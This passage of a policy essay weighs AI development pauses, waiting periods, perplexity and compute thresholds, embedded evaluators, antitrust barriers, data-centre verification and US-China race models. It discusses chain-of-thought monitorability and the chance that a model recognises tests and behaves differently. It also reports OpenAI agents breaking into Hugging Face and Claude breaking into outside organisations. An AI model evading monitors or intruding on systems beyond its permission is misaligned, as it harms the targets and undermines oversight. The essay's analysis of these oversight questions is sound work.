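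Limiting new computing power as well as research would reduce this problem. Even without such a limit, people would keep what they learned during the pause. In the worked example, a year of research cuts the hazard of later development to 38 percent of what it was. The pause would be a mistake only if it made the faster race afterwards more than about 2.4 times as dangerous as it would otherwise have been. That could happen in the LessWrong scenario, in which the slowdown creates a danger that didn't exist before. It seems less likely if METR is right that a shortage of computing power won't stop progress over the next year.

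### How much lead there is to spend

A careful developer that waits may lose its lead to a less careful one. This risk is greatest when a developer waits alone, since a rule that slowed every developer equally would leave them in roughly the same order. Chinese developers could still catch up under an American rule. Amodei argues that a slowdown must not let that happen, and that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits.

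If the United States pauses without China, its lead limits how much time it can gain without falling behind. Epoch AI estimates that lead at about seven months. In the worked example, a seven-month pause lowers the risk from 63 to 46 percent, compared with 37 percent for one year and 22 percent for two. Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than the estimated lead, so it would require a wider lead, Chinese participation, or a willingness to fall behind. Slowing down instead of stopping would use up the lead more slowly, but would also gain less time.

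### People who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence might save many of them by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so delaying it also means more deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 more years to live. If it works, everyone's risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

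(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

This is a statement about averages, and Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97 percent risk. At that risk, a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than 40 certain years, but everyone would almost certainly die. The result also depends heavily on superintelligence reversing ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would put the limit at 33 percent.

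Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety improves. In his simplest timing model, each person has a constant one in 40 risk of dying each year until the launch, and the chance that AI kills everyone falls steadily. He finds that launching immediately is usually best when the risk from AI is low. When it is higher, waiting is better, but typically for less than ten years. The best wait is short if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and also if it is very slow, because people die while little improves.

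Under his assumptions about life expectancy, how long a pause is worthwhile in the worked example depends heavily on the learning rate. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, the 12-month pause raises the chance of survival from 37 to 63 percent, while about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes before they can benefit. That pause is easily worthwhile, even if only people alive today count. In the example, waiting another month stops being worthwhile after about 44 months. If the learning rate were 20 percent a month, that point would come after 23 months, and at 2 percent it would come after about 80. At 1 percent, no pause would be worthwhile.

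The best launch date is later if people care less about the distant future or dislike risking their lives, and sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people. He also models safety tests, which allow a quick launch when a system keeps passing and a longer wait when it keeps failing.

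Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong thread *optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to use the paper's calculation that way, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. A reply defends studying one part of a complicated ethical question at a time, without claiming that this part settles it. Bostrom's model allows for a pause, but he warns that a poorly implemented one could do more harm than good.

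He counts only the interests of people alive today. In the forum version, also called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he acknowledges that other important factors would matter for an overall judgement. In work published in 2003, he showed that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

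## What would a coordinated slowdown limit, and how could it be checked?

In a coordinated slowdown, several developers or countries limit the pace of capability work under a shared rule. This would avoid much of what a developer loses by slowing down alone. But the rule has to limit something measurable, and outsiders have to be able to check whether developers follow it. Some proposals would delay the use of new models in AI research, or require better safeguards before models become more capable. Others would cap computing power or prohibit superintelligence.

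### From three steps to five principles

In July 2026, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in his newsletter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down, but didn't propose a particular limit.

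Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. Each frontier developer would first give embedded evaluators ongoing access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest international agreement to reach. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

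In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier developers, which would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cybersecurity and national security dangers and for loss of control. Developers would also have to host embedded evaluators. The other two principles, a waiting period and capability thresholds, would slow development directly.

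The November plan would give the authorities more power than Amodei had requested in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block or deter the deployment of dangerous ones. By November he also wanted the authorities to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a power over deployment alone would not have covered it.

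Amodei wants a law because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public. OpenAI's leaders also want shared limits, but say much less about enforcement. The statement Altman and Brockman published on 30 November calls for shared industry standards but, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out, does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

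Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that in September Altman welcomed a federal framework but said companies could start without one, and that OpenAI most clearly needed the government's help with international coordination. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the November statement also includes a complaint that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A voluntary standard would solve that problem only if the rivals let someone check their compliance.

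### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Under Amodei's fourth principle, a developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop later frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, Diario TI reports. The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement without human involvement.

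A simple calculation shows how much such a rule would slow development. Suppose a new model would make capability research s times as fast as the previous one. During a wait of W days, researchers keep using the older model and complete W days' worth of work at the old speed. With the new model, the same work would have taken W/s days. The wait therefore delays the next model by

W × (1 − 1/s).

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays its successor by 20 to 30 days. If it makes research four times as fast, the delay is 45 to 68 days. The rule would have a modest effect while people still did most of the research, and a larger one as AI took over. Even if a model could design its successor in an afternoon, a developer could go through only four to six generations a year. The calculation assumes that research speed alone determines when the next model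 is ready. A developer that is also waiting for a new data centre might lose no time.

Developers could evade the rule while technically complying with it. If the waiting period started when training ended, as it does under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, engineers could use an unfinished version of the model for research. They could also have the new model write training examples for an older one, then use the improved older model during the wait. A developer could also release a series of slightly improved models and claim that none was "much more capable" than the one before. To prevent this, the agency could compare each model with the last one that had gone through a full wait.

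An embedded evaluator could check whether a company was misusing the exemption for safety work by examining records of which employees used the new model, on which projects and with how much computing power. This would work only if the company couldn't edit the records and the evaluator understood the research well enough to judge whether it was safety work.

### Capability thresholds tied to safeguards

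Unlike a waiting period, a capability threshold slows a developer only once its model reaches the threshold. Companies began using such thresholds voluntarily as "if-then commitments". Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to an early version of a product, which a company releases with known faults and then improves. He acknowledged they were often vague and lacked extensive justification, but thought waiting for mature research could take decades.

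A vague threshold matters more if it is supposed to stop a company. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One trigger is a fivefold acceleration in progress from one model generation to the next, sustained for several months. By the post's estimate, about three years of progress at the earlier pace could accumulate before this threshold applied. OpenAI also doesn't define a generational improvement or "several months". Outsiders helped test GPT-5.5 for the other dangers that the company tracked, but none assessed self-improvement.

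The post proposes stopping when a model's METR time horizon exceeds two months, as measured by an independent body. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. This limit would be clearer than OpenAI's but hard to measure, because METR would need enough months-long tasks for a reliable estimate and a way to grade the results.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. He proposes no specific thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agency could block a model's training or deployment if the model's safeguards had not improved enough to match its abilities.

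OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. But a company could satisfy a weak regulator with a polished safety case. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't game if it wanted to. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework that it wrote to comply with SB 53, California's transparency law, and another, its scaling policy, that it uses "for real".

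Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that Altman and Brockman propose evolving thresholds that also limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to humans. They argue that something far beyond human understanding could be beyond human control, even if it were perfectly aligned. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient at each threshold.

Their criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. One reason, Brockman explained in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, is that developers currently rely on reading a model's chain of thought, and this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out. Evaluators could test monitorability by giving a model chances to misbehave and recording how often the monitors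 notice. But a model that recognised the test might behave differently afterwards, so a high detection rate wouldn't be conclusive.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed making thresholds comparable between companies by using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and published the company's figures since GPT-3.5.

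Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model repeatedly assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose the correct tokens in a test file are numbered 1 to N, and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_N. Its log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent, its log-perplexity is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0, but no model can reach that on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

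OpenAI tests its models on a snapshot of its own code that they haven't trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last two columns below follow from the published log-perplexities if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard. The probability is a geometric mean.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
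|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues for using perplexity because ordinary benchmarks go out of date, while perplexity has stayed useful since GPT-2. He also thinks AI could make a series of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it. One possible requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

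OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit tied to perplexity but didn't say what it should be. His plan also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman sees a discussion of perplexity as a way to advance the White House Accord. The accord is voluntary, so it would not make a perplexity limit legally binding.

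Developers' log-perplexity figures are hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If the first splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the second into 800 longer ones, their log-perplexities (average loss per token) are 0.80 and 1.00. The second model looks worse only because it splits the text into fewer tokens.

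Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the file, so both models in the example would score 0.29. But a model that has trained on a lot of similar code will still predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on other text. Developers would need a varied test set that none of them had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret.

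Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible in a favourable case. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model, which uses the same tokens as OpenAI, on OpenAI's test data. The model's score of 0.819 puts it roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a statement by Suleyman quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic may have found it harder to publish such figures in November. Mowshowitz thinks the securities rules that applied until 14 December, after its stock-market listing, made doing so risky.

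Perplexity also misses much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although nearly three years separated them. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Google DeepMind researchers also object, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

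The evidence comes mainly from one company and a small amount of test data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits how little data it held out. Equal improvements in perplexity also may not mean equal gains in ability. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the unknown floor, so a regulator might find it hard to decide where to set later limits.

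A legal limit would also give developers a reason to make their models score badly on the test. They could leave most computer code out of pretraining, stay within the limit on a test based on code, and then teach the model to program in a later stage. Or they could keep the base model just inside the limit and put more computing power into reinforcement learning. Evaluators could partly prevent this by choosing the test text themselves and also testing the finished model's abilities.

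I think perplexity is therefore more useful as an early warning than as the only limit. If every developer published comparable figures, outsiders could tell from a sudden drop that pretraining was accelerating, possibly before the resulting products appeared. This requires comparing a company's scores with its own earlier ones, which is easier than comparing them with a rival's.

### A cap on computing power

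A cap could limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, the number of chips a developer owns, or the computing power it devotes to capability research. The number of operations is fairly easy to estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that could each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

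An agency could compare a developer's declaration with its chip purchases and electricity use. It could also set the limit before training began. This is an advantage over a capability threshold, since a developer may discover that a model is dangerous only after training it.

However, computing power becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. If researchers halve the operations needed for a given result, the same cap allows a model that would previously have needed twice the limit. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, considers perplexity much better than computing power because greater efficiency explains a large part of the acceleration in AI research. An agency could lower the cap every year, but it would have to estimate progress that developers keep secret.

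Developers could also exploit the definition of a training run by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, or by using large amounts of uncounted computing power to generate training examples and then training on them within the cap. Like the exemption from the waiting period, a limit on the amount spent on capability research would require someone to decide which experiments counted. In June, Amodei used a computing threshold for the less demanding purpose of identifying which models had to be tested.

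### A moratorium

A moratorium is an agreed or legal halt to a defined kind of AI development. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. It is a short public appeal that names nobody to enforce the ban and gives no test for when a system counts as superintelligence, so a developer could claim to comply by calling its work something else.

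A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, replaces the general goal with limits that inspectors could check. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of computing operations used in AI training, track AI chips, and verify how their owners used them. Existing AI applications could continue. The treaty is effectively a very strict cap on computing power, and developers could try to evade it by the same methods as a looser cap.

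The treaty would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. This ban would cover efficiency improvements that a cap alone would miss, but it would be harder to enforce because a researcher can work out a better training method with few chips or none. Inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews, publications and informants. Governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue, and a broad ban could discourage useful alignment work.

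Clark summarises a report that treats a moratorium as one of several options and defines it as "a verifiable global halt to AI development above specified thresholds". In other options, the United States develops superintelligence with partners that include China, or tries to stay ahead of everyone.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. The first argument is strongest against a halt by the United States alone and has little force against a verified global one. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, the case against a moratorium depends on his other two arguments. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for Amodei's confidence that AI can be built safely.

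### What embedded evaluators can check

Most of these designs need someone who can look inside a company. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies follow their own safety practices and commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. ABC News reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. An outside tester who receives a model shortly before release can measure what it does, but can't see how employees used it in the preceding weeks.

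With enough access, an evaluator could compare a company's public account with its training plans, computing records and internal incident reports, and question the staff who wrote them. That would be enough to detect many of the evasions described above, such as an "unfinished" model that engineers were already using every day. It would help less if the company ran a secret project at another site or if its records were wrong. An outsider might also have missed the warning signs that OpenAI's staff missed before the Hugging Face break-in.

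Evaluators have so far had less access than an employee would, as Mowshowitz complains, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's most informative evidence. Even if the details stay secret, an evaluator could be useful by reading everything and publishing only a judgement on whether the company had complied, as an accountant signs off a company's books without publishing every invoice. But the evaluator, rather than the company, would need the final say over that judgement. Otherwise the public couldn't tell a justified redaction from one that hid a failure.

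Amodei models this arrangement on bank supervision, but bank supervisors work for public authorities and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic's evaluators are there because the company invited them. A law could give evaluators a right of entry, protect them from dismissal after an unwelcome finding, and require them to report serious incidents to an agency.

Who pays the evaluators matters for the same reason. A company that hires its own evaluators can replace a demanding team with a more agreeable one, so evaluators who want their contract renewed have a reason to be lenient. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, charges the banks fees but chooses the examiners itself. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund that an agency would use to hire evaluators. The agency could also rotate evaluators between companies,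 so that none spent years at one company and came to see its habits as normal.

### Why a voluntary agreement could be illegal

Competitors that agree to slow down may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts use two standards. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Other agreements, such as price fixing or an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output, are illegal per se, which means the court doesn't examine their actual effects.

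A court could regard slower development as a restriction on output. If it held the agreement illegal per se, it would be unlikely to accept even a compelling safety argument as a justification. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Supreme Court still held the boycott illegal per se.

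The rule of reason doesn't necessarily help either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept as a defence the claim that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who told a court that racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

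Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk than others. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Companies can also admit evaluators without making any agreement with one another, so Altman is right that they can begin without an exemption. The waiting period and the thresholds are more difficult because they are meant to limit how fast rivals go.

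The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research partial protection from antitrust law. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture, and if its members notify the authorities, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. But the act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict what members research outside it. The act could protect a joint alignment laboratory run by Anthropic and OpenAI, but it wouldn't protect a promise to delay their next models.

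The government could also say that it doesn't plan to sue. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. A favorable letter would reassure companies, but the department could still sue later. The letter also wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as a customer who claimed that the agreement had raised prices.

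A dependable waiver would therefore need an act of Congress. The act would have to specify which limits companies may agree on and for which models, and protect companies that keep to those terms from federal, state and private antitrust suits. An agency should approve and supervise each agreement so that companies can't use safety as a pretext to divide up customers or delay a cheaper product. The act should keep agreements on prices and pay illegal, restrict the exchange of commercial secrets, and expire unless Congress renews it. It wouldn't bind competition authorities in Europe.

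Congress could avoid most of this problem by setting the limits itself, because a developer that obeys a waiting period required by law isn't making an agreement with its rivals. Amodei's November principles take this approach, whereas OpenAI's shared standards could need a waiver if companies agreed to stop at a common threshold.

The timetable for either kind of law is uncertain. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, so any bill will also depend on the new committee leaders' priorities.

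### Checking data centres

Evaluators in an office can't rule out a hidden training run elsewhere. To do that, inspectors would have to know where the large collections of AI chips are, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. Each of these is harder to find out than the one before.

Inspectors can find chips by combining manufacturers' sales records with visits to data centres. The largest sites are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling, which satellite images can reveal. Small sites and smuggled chips are much easier to miss. A chip could also help prove its location by answering a coded signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This works only if nobody can copy the chip's secret key to a device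 somewhere else.

Power use can show that a data centre's chips are busy, but they could be either training a model or serving customers. Training on many chips usually requires them to exchange large amounts of data very quickly. Inspectors could therefore monitor the connections between groups of chips, or limit the speed of those connections so that the groups could answer customers' questions but not easily train one large model together. Developers might respond by finding training methods that need less communication.

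Inspectors could check what a developer computed by repeating part of the work. The developer would save its model at regular intervals during training and record a digital fingerprint of each saved version, so that it couldn't alter them later unnoticed. Inspectors would then choose random segments of the run, repeat the calculations and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the segments, a check of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

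Repeating the calculations would require access to the model and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors could do the work on a secure computer inside the data centre and take away only the result. But both sides would have to trust that computer, and the comparison would have to allow for small numerical differences between chips. The method also checks only the training runs that a developer declares, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of its chips.

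Some of these checks are ready to use. With permission to enter, inspectors could count chips, examine purchase records and measure electricity use with existing equipment. An embedded evaluator could run a perplexity test on a declared model the same way Microsoft did. Monitoring devices that rival governments could trust to identify a prohibited training run without exposing secrets need more development and testing against people trying to cheat.

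MIRI's researchers believed in 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that better AI methods could weaken it. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors have to find ever smaller groups of chips. These inspection methods are best suited to enforcing a cap on computing power, because inspectors can count chips. They would be of little use for enforcing Amodei's waiting period, because the same chips might run the same model for both permitted safety research and forbidden capability research, and only someone who understood the project could tell the difference.

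## Can a slowdown work if China does not join?

An American law, or an agreement among American companies, would leave Chinese developers free to carry on. President Trump raised this objection when he rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Aditya Sinha quotes both remarks in a column for The New Indian Express.

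The argument is that superintelligence would let the country that owns it dominate every other, perhaps permanently. If the more careful country stops, a less careful builder, possibly a dictatorship, will still create it. Some Chinese companies want to build it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited his plan when it warned that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

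This argument combines a forecast that China would overtake a slower United States with a judgement that this would be worse than the added risk of racing. Either claim could be true even if the other is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, even counting the danger from Chinese models, but raises the chance that China reaches superintelligence first by 30 points. The pause is then worthwhile for the United States if China getting there first would be less than a third as bad as the catastrophe. Most people who think the catastrophe means human extinction would probably accept that trade, but someone who considers Chinese domination almost as bad as extinction would not.

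In November, Bessent also called American AI companies "our shield" against attacks by foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Better models can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them, so a long pause could leave American networks exposed. But he also claimed that any AI-based attack people see comes from Chinese models, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). That claim is wrong, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and Claude broke into three outside organisations.

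### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Game theorists disagree about what kind of game the United States and China are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The invented payoffs below show how good each outcome is for the United States. China's payoffs mirror them.

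| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| The United States races, China pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The United States pauses, China races | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in whether winning alone is better than a joint pause. If it is better, neither side can trust a promise to pause without some way to punish cheating. If it is worse, because the winner might lose control of what it built, the only reason to cheat is fear that the other side will. With these numbers, the United States should pause if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

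*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, belongs in the right-hand column. They argue that a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. The model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 RAND Corporation paper covers both columns, although the paper's title includes "A Prisoner's Dilemma". Which column applies depends on whether the advantage of going first outweighs the harm from misaligned AI.

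A joint pause can hold only if both governments see the game as a trust dilemma. If Beijing feared losing control but Washington still thought winning alone was best, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing would then race too. Each government also has to know how the other ranks the outcomes. Trump's four words suggest the ranking in the left-hand column, though he may privately believe something else.

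### When a self-interested state would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a purely self-interested state would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state faster and so more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of escaping control and ruining both states. If a pausing state wins, its AI is safe.

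The model has four variables. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when a rival's safe win is as good as one's own, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad the catastrophe is compared with the value of a safe win, which is set at 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to represent doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formulas a higher σ only makes the result of the race more random.

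Depending on these values, the states end up in one of four situations:

- In Safe Harmony, both pause because the catastrophe would be so costly.
- In Preemption, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level and the catastrophe seems tolerable.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, as in the trust dilemma above.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower sees a chance to overtake.

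Write r for the 15 percent risk and q for the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

Both thresholds rise with q because a state that races takes some of its rival's chance of winning, and it can take more from a rival that is likely to win. The values below follow from these formulas. The base case has W = 1, σ = 0.1 and two equal states, and each of the next four rows changes one assumption. In the last two rows, one state has an 88 percent chance of winning.

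| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is at least | Pauses even if the rival races, when C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty doubled (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Uncertainty halved (σ = 0.05) | 2.2 | 53 |
| 5 percent risk when racing | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Leader with an 88 percent chance | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follower with a 12 percent chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

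In the base case, two equal states can sustain a joint pause once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Neither would pause alone unless a catastrophe were almost nine times as bad. Between those two thresholds, whether they pause depends on whether they trust each other.

### Which assumption matters most?

Roussel and colleagues regard the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence as the key variable, and for a joint pause they are right. If the risk is 15 percent, the first threshold cannot exceed 1/0.15 − 1, or about 5.7, regardless of the gap, the winner's advantage or the uncertainty. A government should therefore join a pause if it expects its rival to observe it and thinks a catastrophe would be at least six times as bad as victory would be good. Most people would consider extinction much worse than that.

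The uncertainty matters at least as much for a pause by one state alone. Halving σ raises the threshold from 8.9 to 53, because a small increase in speed then makes victory much more likely. The threshold has no upper limit, so a government convinced that speed will decide the race could value survival very highly and still refuse to pause alone.

Sinha objects to giving the cost so much weight because a large enough cost justifies any pause, and the people who want the pause are the ones who estimate its size. The 15 percent risk is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues based it on several expert surveys that asked different questions, including some in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction was about 5 percent. In their formulas, a lower risk also means that racing gains less speed. If racing carried a 5 percent risk but gained as much speed as before, the cost would have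 to be 6.8, rather than 1.6, for two equal states to sustain a joint pause.

The model assumes that if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with the same odds as before and without delay or danger. I think this assumption favours a moratorium more than any of the four variables does. It makes the pause closer to an agreement to build superintelligence carefully than to a halt. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits and might end before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely. A government that doubted the pause would lead to safe AI would need a larger C to accept it.

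The states also choose only once, so neither can start by pausing and resume if the other cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, that ability to respond makes restraint possible. Adding it here might make a joint pause easier to sustain, provided each country could detect cheating in time. Roussel and colleagues mention repeated moves, more countries and a middle option between racing and pausing as possible extensions.

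Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check their claim that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president and several countries set up AI safety institutes. Trump's remarks in September 2026 are evidence against the claim.

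### Is China racing?

China may not be racing to build superintelligence, which weakens the forecast that it would overtake a slower United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet seem determined to get there first, and finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It also quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American policy has been inconsistent, since Washington has let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which are useful for training AI, to China under certain conditions.

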